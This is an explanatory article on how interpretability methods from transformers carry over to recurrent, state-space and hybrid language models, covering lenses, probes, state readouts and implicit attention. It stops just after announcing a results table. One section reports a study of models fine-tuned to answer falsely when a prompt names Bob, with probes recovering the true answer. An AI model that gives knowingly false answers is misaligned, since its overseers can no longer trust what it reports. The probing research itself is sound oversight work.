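# Applying transformer interpretability methods to recurrent, state-space and hybrid language models

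## How do recurrent models differ from transformers?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers record the network's intermediate values, train small classifiers on them, or alter them and observe the effect on the output. They developed most of their methods on transformers, the architecture of most large language models, in which an operation called attention moves information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another.

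Recurrent language models use a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state, in place of attention. A recurrent layer updates this state at each token and carries it to the next. If the update is linear in the state, the layer is a state-space model (SSM). Hybrid models contain both recurrent and attention layers, and several model families released in 2025 and 2026 are hybrids. Whether an interpretability method works on recurrent or hybrid models depends on which parts of the transformer the method relies on.

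### The transformer layer

A transformer turns each token into a vector. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it back, so the vector at each position is a running sum of layer outputs, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. At position $t$ a head computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to $t$, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form, with $d_k$ the length of a key,

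$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. This makes the transformer easy to study. It also means, as *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) points out, that training compute grows with the square of the text's length and generation needs a cache that grows with every token.

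### What the main methods do

- The logit lens turns an intermediate layer's vector directly into a next-token prediction, and the tuned lens does so through a trained affine map.
- A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from internal activations.
- Attribution methods give each input token a share of the responsibility for a prediction.
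- Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with its value from another run and measures how the output changes.
- Ablation replaces an internal value with zero, with an average or with its value on a corrupted prompt, to see whether the model needed it.
- A knockout blocks the information that flows from one token position to another.
- Rank-one model editing (ROME) makes a small change to one weight matrix so that the model gives a different answer about a chosen fact.
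- Circuit discovery looks for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that suffices for a given behaviour; the ACDC algorithm tests connections one at a time, and edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching all of them from gradients.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries, called features, of a large dictionary.
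- A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to internal activations to change the model's behaviour; state steering adds one to the recurrent state.

### From attention to a recurrence

Take the softmax out of attention and the sum over past tokens can be regrouped. The output $\sum_i v_i (k_i^\top q_t)$ equals $\left(\sum_i k_i v_i^\top\right)^{\!\top} q_t$, and the bracket no longer contains the query. A layer can therefore keep the bracket as a running total and forget the individual tokens. In the notation of Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*,

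$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t .$$

The state $S_t$ is a matrix with one row per key dimension and one column per value dimension. Each token writes one outer product into it, and the query reads it. If all keys had length one and stood at right angles to each other, a query equal to $k_i$ would return exactly $v_i$. But only $d_k$ such keys exist in $d_k$ dimensions. Once a text needs more associations than that, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, note, stored items collide and exact retrieval suffers. Nothing ever leaves this simple state either, so later designs add a way of forgetting:

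$$S_t = (\text{decay})\, S_{t-1} + \text{write}, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t .$$

The models below differ mainly in what they put in the two slots. (Yang and colleagues use the transpose of $S_t$, which turns every product around but changes nothing else.)

### Mamba

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, started from state-space models whose update was the same at every token. Such a layer cannot keep one word and skip the next on the basis of what the words are. Their remedy was to compute the update's coefficients from the input, which they call selection. Each channel, meaning each coordinate of the layer's internal vector, has a state $h_t$ of $N$ numbers:

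$$h_t = \bar A_t \odot h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t, \qquad \bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \quad \bar B_t \approx \Delta_t B_t ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The matrix $A$ is diagonal, so the $N$ numbers decay independently. Put the channels' states side by side as columns and the common form reappears.

| Mamba-1 symbol | What it does | Counterpart in the common notation |
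|---|---|---|
| $x_t$ | content the token contributes | value $v_t$, after scaling by $\Delta_t$ |
| $B_t$ | direction in which the content enters the state | key $k_t$ (write) |
| $C_t$ | direction along which the layer reads the state | query $q_t$ (read) |
| $\Delta_t$ | step size, separate for each channel | sets both the decay and the strength of the write |
| $A$ | learned constant rate | with $\Delta_t$, gives the decay $\exp(\Delta_t A)$ |

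The step size $\Delta_t$ has no exact counterpart in attention. Gu and Dao work out the smallest case, with $N=1$, $A=-1$ and $B=1$. There $\Delta_t$ is the softplus of a linear function $z_t$ of the input, so $\exp(-\Delta_t) = 1/(1+e^{z_t})$, and the recurrence becomes

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(z_t),$$

with $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. This is the gate of a classical recurrent network. A large step wipes the state and takes in the current token; a small one keeps the state and ignores the token. Remembering and writing hang on the same number, which matters to anyone who wants to intervene on only one of them.

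*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the larger layer that contains the recurrence. The layer first projects the residual vector into two wider vectors. One passes through a short convolution over time, which mixes each channel's current value with its values at the three preceding tokens, then through a nonlinearity and the SSM. The other passes only through a nonlinearity and becomes the output gate. The layer multiplies the two results entry by entry, projects the product back to the original width and adds it to the residual stream. $B_t$, $C_t$ and $\Delta_t$ are all computed from the vector after the convolution, so they already depend on earlier tokens.

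Mamba has no separate MLP layers. Gu and Dao merged the MLP into the Mamba block, and two of these blocks have about as many parameters as one transformer layer of the same width. A Mamba model therefore has about twice as many layers as a transformer of the same width and parameter count, so a reader used to transformers may misjudge how deep a given layer is. Layer 39, for example, is about four-fifths of the way through the 370-million-parameter model that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied, which has 48 layers.

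Mamba-2 simplifies the decay to a single number per head:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad 0 < \alpha_t \le 1 .$$

In Mamba-2, Dao and Gu give up some expressive power for much faster training. They describe Mamba-1 as having heads of width 1 that share $B_t$ and $C_t$, whereas Mamba-2 typically has heads of width 64 or 128, as transformers do. They also moved the input-dependent projections to the start of the block, where the projections run in parallel. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024) note in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* that Mamba-2 also adds a normalisation after the output gate.

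The effect of the forget gate $\alpha_t$ compounds across tokens, so a constant value of 0.99 would leave a write with 37 per cent of its strength after 100 tokens and under 1 per cent after 500. Since the gate depends on the input, the model can keep it near one through a passage and lower it at a boundary, but the gate acts on everything in that head's state at once.

### RWKV

RWKV is a separate line of recurrent models, of which RWKV-4 was the first official public version according to *A Survey of RWKV* (2024). Each block has a time-mixing part, in the role of attention, and a channel-mixing part, in the role of the MLP. Time mixing computes three vectors $r_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$, each from a learned blend of the current token's vector and the preceding one's, a device known as token shift. It then takes a weighted average, channel by channel:

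$$wkv_t = \frac{\sum_{i<t} e^{-(t-1-i)w + k_i} \odot v_i + e^{u+k_t} \odot v_t}{\sum_{i<t} e^{-(t-1-i)w + k_i} + e^{u+k_t}}, \qquad o_t = W_o\,(\sigma(r_t)\odot wkv_t).$$

Here $w$ is a learned decay rate and $u$ is a learned bonus for the current token. Both sums can be computed recurrently. The numerator's running total is $m_t = e^{-w} \odot m_{t-1} + e^{k_t} \odot v_t$, and the denominator's is the same without $v_t$, so the state consists of two vectors rather than a matrix. *RWKVQuant* (2025) likens $r$, $k$ and $v$ to the queries, keys and values of attention. In this version, $r$ is only loosely like a query, because $r_t$ is not compared with any key. It just scales the finished average, which makes it an output gate.

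Later versions came closer to the other families. The decay in RWKV-4 is the same whatever the text, while RWKV-6 computes it from the input. RWKV-7, which Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, introduced, has a matrix state and an update that Yang and colleagues summarise, here transposed, as

$$S_t = (\mathrm{diag}(d_t) - b_t a_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top ,$$

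with input-dependent vectors $d_t$, $a_t$ and $b_t$. Each row of the state decays at its own rate, and the subtracted term removes content along a chosen direction.

### Gated DeltaNet

Removing chosen content is the idea behind the delta rule. Before a token writes its value under key $k_t$, the layer reads what the state already holds there, $S_{t-1}^\top k_t$, and subtracts a fraction $\beta_t$ of it. Yang and colleagues combined this with Mamba-2's forget gate:

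$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top .$$

The layer normalises its keys to length one. Reading the new state with the same key then gives

$$S_t^\top k_t = \alpha_t(1-\beta_t)\,S_{t-1}^\top k_t + \beta_t v_t .$$

The new value completely replaces the old one when $\beta_t = 1$, and the state only decays when $\beta_t = 0$. Content stored under keys orthogonal to $k_t$ does not change except for the decay by $\alpha_t$.

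Yang and colleagues tested the effects of the delta rule and the forget gate in models of 1.3 billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The models had to retrieve a value stored with its key in a long text. With 8,000 tokens of repetitive synthetic filler, where the only difficulty is retaining one item, DeltaNet (the delta rule with no forget gate) scored 98.8 per cent, Gated DeltaNet 91.8 and Mamba-2 30.4. With 4,000 tokens of real essays as filler and long random identifiers as values, the scores were 22.4, 27.6 and 4.6. Adding the forget gate to DeltaNet lowered recall in the easier test and raised it slightly in the harder one, where the text contains more information worth storing, but all three models did poorly on the harder test.

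Apart from its recurrence, the block is more like a transformer block than Mamba's is. Queries, keys and values each pass through a linear projection, a short convolution and a nonlinearity. The layer normalises and gates the recurrence's output, and a separate MLP follows.

Newer variants modify the same equation. Kimi Delta Attention lets each key channel decay at its own rate, and Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces the single $\beta_t$ with one gate for erasing and another for writing. Mamba-3 does not erase, but each of its updates includes a term from the preceding token as well as one from the current token, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues show. The change in its state at token $t$ therefore does not come from token $t$ alone.

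### Which transformer assumptions survive

Mamba and RWKV keep the transformer's residual stream. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, write the Mamba update as $h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + o^{(\ell)}$, where $o^{(\ell)}$ is the output of block $\ell$, which is the same rule transformers use. *Exploring RWKV for Memory Efficient and Low Latency Streaming ASR* (2023), which adapts RWKV to speech recognition, describes its block as two such additions, one for time mixing and one for channel mixing. A method that needs only a vector per token and per layer can therefore be applied to the residual stream in all these models.

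Besides the residual stream, which carries information up through the layers at each position, a recurrent model has a state in each recurrent layer that carries information along the text. The next layer receives only what the current layer reads out of its state and adds to the residual stream. Transformers also carry information along the text within each layer, in the cache of past keys and values, but the cache has a separate entry for each token. An experimenter can delete the seventh token's entry and leave the rest unchanged, whereas a recurrent layer adds that token's write to all the others and scales it by every later decay. Under the delta rule, how much a token changes the state also depends on what the state already held.

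| Assumption | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | RWKV-4 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer has separate heads | No; every channel has its own state, and all share $B_t$ and $C_t$ | Yes | No; the average runs channel by channel | Yes |
| Attention weights can be read off | No | No | No | No |
| One mechanism moves information between tokens | No; convolution and state | No; convolution and state | No; token shift and state | No; convolutions and state |
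| The MLP is distinct from token mixing | No; one block does both | No; one block does both | Partly; channel mixing also takes in the preceding token | Yes |
| Layers communicate only through the residual stream | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Recurrent layers don't compute attention weights in their ordinary operation, though researchers can derive comparable weights by unrolling the recurrence. The difference in the third row is easier to overlook. A knockout in a transformer only has to block attention, but Mamba has two routes between tokens, the convolution and the SSM. Because the convolution feeds the SSM, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso corrupted the convolution's input to block both.

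### Hybrid models

A fixed-size state takes little compute to run but loses detail, so developers add attention layers to recover it. On six retrieval tasks built from real documents, Yang and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter transformer averaged 37.0 per cent and Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6. Two hybrids of recurrent layers and sliding-window attention (attention limited to a recent stretch of text) averaged 39.0 and 40.1. The inputs were no longer than 2,000 tokens and the window was the same size, so attention could cover the whole input. The scores therefore do not show how well the hybrids retrieve text from beyond the window.

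*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) gives a formal argument for combining recurrent and attention layers. In its toy task, a model reads $n$ bits and then an index $j$, and must combine bit $j$ with the parity of the whole string (whether the number of ones is odd or even). If the model stores all numbers at a fixed precision, one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can solve the task without writing intermediate steps. A model with only attention layers has to write a number of steps that grows polynomially with the input length. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers needs a state of at least $n-1$ bits, however many steps it writes. The proof shows what these models can express, but not whether trained hybrids divide the work this way.

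Among released models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 48 layers and alternates runs of Gated DeltaNet layers with gated attention layers, according to the model card that Steifer cites. Gated attention is ordinary softmax attention with a sigmoid gate on each head's output. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes Qwen3-Next's successor, Qwen3.5, as having three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. That description comes from a practitioner, not from Alibaba. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid also uses Gated DeltaNet in place of most of its attention layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear combines attention with Kimi Delta Attention.

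NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0 use recurrent layers from the Mamba family. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes base models of 8, 47 and 56 billion parameters that match or exceed the accuracy of similar-sized transformers such as Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 while running up to three times faster. Most hybrids alternate attention layers with recurrent layers, but some put attention and a recurrence side by side within a single layer.

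Interpretability researchers have often studied models built quite differently from Qwen3-Next. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied a 370-million-parameter model, and Sharma and colleagues studied one with 2.8 billion parameters. Both are pure Mamba-1 models, with no attention layers, separate MLPs or delta rule. A finding about how Mamba's merged block stores a fact therefore does not show where to look in Qwen3-Next, which has separate MLPs.

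## Can predictions and concepts be read from intermediate layers?

Mamba and RWKV keep the transformer's residual stream, so lenses and probes should run on them with little change, and in tests so far they mostly do. The recurrent state is harder to read because it uses different coordinates from the residual stream, and at least one kind of small recurrent network stores tokens in a form that ordinary probes miss.

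### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual vector at layer $\ell$ for some token position, and $F_\ell$ the update which that layer computes. The final vector is $h_\ell$ plus all the updates still to come. The model normalises this sum and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{scores} = \text{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big] W_U .$$

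The logit lens drops the sum:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[h_\ell]\, W_U .$$

This is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The derivation holds whatever $F_\ell$ computes. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) points out that the method needs only "pre-norm" residual blocks, which normalise their input and then add their output to the stream. A Mamba block meets this condition just as an attention layer does. Paulo and colleagues think it is unclear whether a lens makes sense for the original 2017 transformer, which normalises after each addition and so rescales the stream at every layer.

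The logit lens also assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is often untrue. The tuned lens corrects for this with a trained affine map for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

*LLM Microscope* (2025) describes training the lens to minimise the KL divergence between its prediction and the model's final one. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The training target is the model's own output, not the correct next token.

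In the first systematic test on recurrent models, Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and for the 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4. They compared these with lenses for Pythia, a family of transformers. All of these models were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, and the lenses used a held-out part of it. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers.

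The logit lens did much worse on Mamba's early layers than on RWKV-4's, although the two were similar in later layers. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's tied embeddings, which use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token scores at the output. In early layers, the residual vector is still close to the current token's embedding. An embedding usually matches itself better than it matches any other, so the lens returns the token that the model has just read. Tying embeddings is unrelated to recurrence, so a transformer with tied embeddings should show the same effect. Mamba's tuned lens also had higher perplexity than the others at the same fraction of depth, at every model size. Paulo and colleagues only hypothesize that tied embeddings explain this result too, and the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle it.

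Lens readings are easy to overinterpret in any architecture. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

### Probes on models that give false answers

Paulo and colleagues also tested whether a probe can find the right answer inside a recurrent model that outputs a wrong one. Repeating an earlier transformer experiment on "quirky" models, they fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each of eleven tasks, and did the same with BTLM-3b, a transformer pretrained on the same data as Mamba.

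They then trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. This imitates a situation where people can check only a model's easy answers. They measured AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Paulo and colleagues tried seven probing methods and reported averages over the eleven tasks for six of them. Some methods use contrast pairs, in which the same question appears once with each possible answer.

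| Probing method | Uses labels | Mamba 2.8b | BTLM-3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | No | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering (CRC) | No | 0.71 | 0.68 |

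(The paper's summary gives 0.52 for the transformer's logistic regression on contrast pairs, but its own task-by-task scores average 0.71.)

On average, the probes therefore transferred at least as well on Mamba as on the transformer, but scores varied widely between tasks. Most methods scored 0.97 or 0.98 on Mamba's sentiment task, while all of them were near 0.5 on two of the arithmetic tasks. CCS, which looks for a direction that gives a statement and its opposite consistent probabilities, ranged from 0.48 to 0.98. The unsupervised methods' scores also depended on the training prompts. When Paulo and colleagues trained them on all contexts together instead of only Alice's, CRC fell to 0.69 on Mamba and CCS fell to 0.54 on both models, which is close to guessing. This matters because methods that need no labels would be most useful where nobody knows the right answers.

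A related test for flagging Bob prompts as anomalous combined the probe outputs from all layers into one vector and measured how far each hard example lay from the easy Alice examples. Its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba, slightly below the 0.81 to 0.85 on the transformer.

### Reading the recurrent state

All of those probes took the residual stream as their input. Researchers were reading the states of recurrent networks before transformers existed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the practice to Elman, who in 1991 applied principal component analysis to a small network's hidden states as it processed sentences. In 2015 and 2016, other researchers found single neurons in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. A Mamba-2 state is less convenient to read because it consists of a separate matrix for every head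 in every layer.

The direct approach is to flatten these matrices into one vector and train a probe on it. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, did this with two Mamba-2 models of 8 and 7.3 billion parameters. They wanted to know why Mamba retrieves poorly even when the question comes before the text and the model could in principle keep one item and ignore the rest. Each prompt named a target person and then listed many people, each with one of 20 professions. The probe had to recover the target's profession from the state some entries after the target's own. In half of the prompts, a marker word came directly before the target's entry.

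With the marker, the profession was easier to decode, and from much earlier layers. In a version of the task with phone numbers, the marker more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long lists. Yarden and colleagues conclude that the unmarked prompts fail mainly because the model does not store the target properly, not because it cannot retrieve what it stored. Comparing the two kinds of prompt is more informative than either probe's accuracy alone, because both probes are equally affected by the size of the flattened state, which contains far more numbers than a residual vector and so gives a probe more chances to fit accidental patterns.

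The logit lens cannot read a state directly, because the state does not share the residual stream's coordinates. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, supply the missing conversion with a Jacobian lens, a method that other researchers had introduced for transformers. For each layer they compute how the final residual vectors change when the flattened state $s_{\ell,t}$ changes slightly, and average this over 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text:

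$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{StateLens}(s_{\ell,t}) = \text{Norm}[J_\ell\, s_{\ell,t}]\,W_U ,$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the final residual vectors at the current and later positions. The fit uses no concept labels, so the lens cannot learn to compute the concept for itself as a trained probe might.

Wang and Reid tested whether the lens recovers the intermediate concepts a model needs to reach an answer. For example, if a prompt asks what lies north of the state containing the Space Needle, Seattle is an intermediate concept and Canada is the answer. They scored each lens from 0 to 1 by how high such concepts ranked in the vocabulary at the best layer. On the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the state lens beat the logit lens, the tuned lens and the residual stream's own Jacobian lens on all six families of tasks. It scored 0.795 on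 order of operations in arithmetic, against 0.460 for the residual Jacobian lens, and 0.706 on correcting typing errors, against 0.303. It scored only 0.101 on poetry, not far above a control with shuffled state coordinates.

The two readings also complement each other. On multi-step questions, the residual lens scored 0.475, the state lens 0.557 and a normalised combination 0.679. When Wang and Reid shuffled the state's coordinates before combining, the score fell to 0.431, so the gain did not come just from adding more numbers. In prompts that list 80 words, earlier words stayed readable in the state while their visibility in the residual stream changed. A residual-stream lens on a recurrent model can therefore miss concepts that are still readable in its state.

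There is much less evidence for hybrid models. Wang and Reid include one hybrid, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, as a control. It combines Mamba-2, attention and mixture-of-experts layers (layers that send each token to a few of many small networks). They describe their combined reading of its residual stream and recurrent state as incomplete, because a hybrid can also keep information in the attention layers' cache of keys and values. A concept that is absent from both the residual stream and the recurrent state may still be in that cache.

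### Board games

Board games give probes a precise target because the moves determine the true position. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained only on sequences of Othello moves. Nonlinear probes could recover the board from its activations, but linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed on the same kind of model if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Because the player to move changes every turn, "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and a linear probe cannot undo that switch.

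A probe's score needs to be compared with what a probe could achieve without any model of the game. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the Othello probes with a baseline that uses where the players have placed discs but ignores the captures that flip them. The linear black-and-white probe was about 74 per cent accurate, which was worse than the baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was 99 per cent accurate and achieved 92 per cent of the possible improvement over the baseline.

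Independent developers have extended this work to Mamba. alxndrTL trained Mamba models on Othello, and HaileyStormC, in *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, drew on that project when choosing the shape of a 50-million-parameter Mamba trained on chess games. HaileyStormC trained linear probes for the strength of the position, the change in strength after the latest move and the balance of material. The material probe was accurate across most layers, which HaileyStormC interpreted as evidence that the model tracks where the pieces are. The probes don't establish this, because a model could keep a running count of captures without representing what is on any square. The report also gives no baseline like those the Othello probes now have.

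The choice of labels would also matter when probing a recurrent state for the board. With "mine" and "yours", the labels swap at every move. Mamba's decay factors are positive, so they can shrink a stored value but cannot reverse its sign. The state might therefore more easily store discs as black or white, with later computation converting them to "mine" and "yours". An experimenter would have to try both labellings before concluding that the state does not represent the board.

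### Tokens stored by magnitude

Linear probes assume that a concept corresponds to a direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a recurrent network for which this assumption fails. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older recurrent design with a single state vector, to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them in order. Networks of every size repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences exactly.

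The smallest networks gave each symbol the same direction wherever it occurred, and encoded its position by its size. In simplified form,

$$h \approx \gamma\, e(i_1) + \gamma^2 e(i_2) + \gamma^3 e(i_3) + \dots, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1 ,$$

where $e(i_j)$ is the vector for the $j$-th symbol. The first symbol dominates the sum, so the network can output it. The network then receives that output as its next input and removes the symbol's contribution, which leaves the second symbol dominant. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because each layer becomes readable only after the network has removed the one outside it. The code saves space: with 30 symbols and nine positions, a separate direction for every combination would mean 270 directions in a state of 64 numbers, while the onion needs only 30.

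To test this, they tried to change one symbol in the stored sequence and checked whether the network then repeated the edited version. For the linear hypothesis, they searched for a separate subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and replaced its contents with those from another run. For the onion hypothesis, they added the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled for the position.

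| Accuracy of the edit, by size of the state | 64 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear subspace per pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled difference of symbol vectors | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At size 64, a linear probe and a small neural-network probe that predicted the whole sequence at once failed to decode the sequence, as did a recurrent probe that did not receive its own previous outputs. Probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded, and one designed for the onion code reached 98 per cent accuracy. The state still contained the information that the other probes failed to decode, so a failed probe does not show that information has been lost.

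It is unknown whether language models do this. Csordás and colleagues suspect that it can happen in state-space models but did not test any, and their larger GRUs used ordinary linear subspaces. An onion representation also suits only recall in a fixed order, which is a small part of what a language model does. Still, the Mamba-2 update has a similar form. If several tokens have similar keys, the state holds a sum of their values, and the forget gate shrinks the older ones more.

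### From readable to used

A successful probe shows that a property can be computed from the activations, but the probe may be doing the computing, and the model may never use the property. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the nonlinear Othello probes may have computed the board themselves. When the experimenters edited the board that the probe decoded, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, which partly answers this concern.

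Yarden and colleagues show that information can be readable in Mamba-2 several layers before it is used. They trained probes at each layer to distinguish the target entry's last digit from other entries' digits. Without the marker word, this distinction became fully decodable from the token's representation after nearly 10 layers. The gates $\Delta_t$, which control how strongly the layer writes, are computed from the same representation by what is essentially one linear layer, yet the distinction became decodable from them only several layers later. The gates are harder to probe because they have just one number per head, but the later rise in decodability shows that they can carry the distinction.

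Replacing the gate values of the target's ten digits with values from the marked prompt raised accuracy on the unmarked prompt almost to the marked level, and the reverse swap removed the marker's benefit. The gain came mostly from early and middle layers, including some where the gates did not yet reflect which entry to keep. A probe on the residual stream could already identify the target in those layers, but the probe alone would not have shown whether the gates were using that information.

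Wang and Reid found a similar gap when they edited the concepts their lens recovered. In one type of prompt, the model has to infer a country that the prompt doesn't name in order to answer a question about it, such as what language is spoken there. Changing Brazil to Mexico should change the answer from Portuguese to Spanish. These edits often made the model output the new concept itself, which would be "Mexico" in this example. The direction that makes a model name a concept may therefore not be the one it uses to reason with that concept.

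## Can a recurrent layer be read as an attention matrix?

Researchers can use the decays, writes and reads from a particular run to compute how much each token drew on every earlier one. They use this implicit attention matrix to rank input tokens by importance and to block information between chosen tokens. The matrix describes exactly how the layer combined its inputs in that run, but it is a poor predictor of what would happen if the text were different.

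### Unrolling the recurrence

Take the Mamba-2 update, $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ with output $o_t = S_t^\top q_t$, and start from an empty state. Substituting the update into itself until no earlier state remains gives

$$o_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} M_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad M_{t,s} = q_t^\top \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}\alpha_r\Big) k_s .$$

The weight from token $s$ to token $t$ is the read at $t$, times every decay from $s+1$ to $t$, times the write at $s$. The decay at $s$ does not appear because it acts on the state before the write at $s$.

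Suppose the state is a single number, all reads, writes and values equal 1, and the decays at the second and third tokens are 0.5 and 0.9. Then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.45&0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the last row, the first token's write is multiplied by both decays ($0.5\times0.9=0.45$), the second token's by only the second decay (0.9), and the third token's by neither. Running the recurrence step by step gives states of 1, 1.5 and 2.35, and the last row also adds up to 2.35.

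Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived the equivalent formula for Mamba-1:

$$M_{t,s} = C_t\Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}\bar A_r\Big)\bar B_s .$$

Every channel has its own matrix, since every channel has its own step size and decay rates. A small vision version of Mamba has 384 channels per layer, compared with three attention heads in a comparable transformer. The matrices within a layer resemble each other, though, because all channels share $B$ and $C$. In older state-space models, whose coefficients do not depend on the input, the matrix is the same for every text, so it cannot show what the model selected from a particular text.

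Ali and colleagues compared matrices from a 130-million-parameter Mamba with those of a similar-sized Pythia transformer and found them alike. In both models, links between distant tokens appeared mainly in the deeper layers. But their images of the Mamba matrices show absolute values rescaled to a common range, which hides the sign and overall size of the weights.

### Adding the convolution and the gate

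The matrix $M$ covers only the SSM. Wolf and colleagues also include the Mamba block's convolution, activation and output gate by turning each into a matrix:

- The convolution becomes a matrix $F$ whose rows are shifted copies of the filter.
- The activation is $\text{SiLU}(x)=x\,\sigma(x)$, so fixing $\sigma(x)$ at the value it took leaves a diagonal matrix $Z$.
- The output gate, fixed in the same way, is a diagonal matrix $G$.

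The matrix for the whole block, again one per channel, is the product

$$H = G\,M\,Z\,F .$$

For Mamba-2, another diagonal matrix on the left represents the normalisation after the gate. Through the convolution, token $s$ also contributes to the writes of the next three tokens. The entry $H_{t,s}$ includes this contribution, which $M_{t,s}$ omits. The formula leaves out bias terms and the block's input and output projections, which mix channels but not tokens.

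Wolf and colleagues apply the same construction to RWKV and to Griffin, a recurrent architecture from Google DeepMind. RWKV-4 needs little rearranging because its recurrence already computes a weighted average, with positive weights that sum to one before the output gate scales them. For simplicity, the RWKV formula ignores token shift in the values, so it leaves out part of what each token receives from the previous one.

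### Do high weights mark the inputs that matter?

The usual test masks the input piece by piece, in order of the scores derived from the matrix. Masking the highest-scoring pieces first should quickly reduce the model's accuracy, while masking the lowest-scoring pieces first should have little effect. Ali and colleagues ran this test on a vision transformer and on Vision Mamba, an image classifier that treats patches of an image as tokens. Wolf and colleagues repeated it with the whole-block matrix.

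Both groups computed the scores in three ways. Raw attention averages the matrices over layers. Rollout adds the identity matrix to each layer's average matrix, to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. Attribution also weights the entries by gradients. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over masking levels from 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels.

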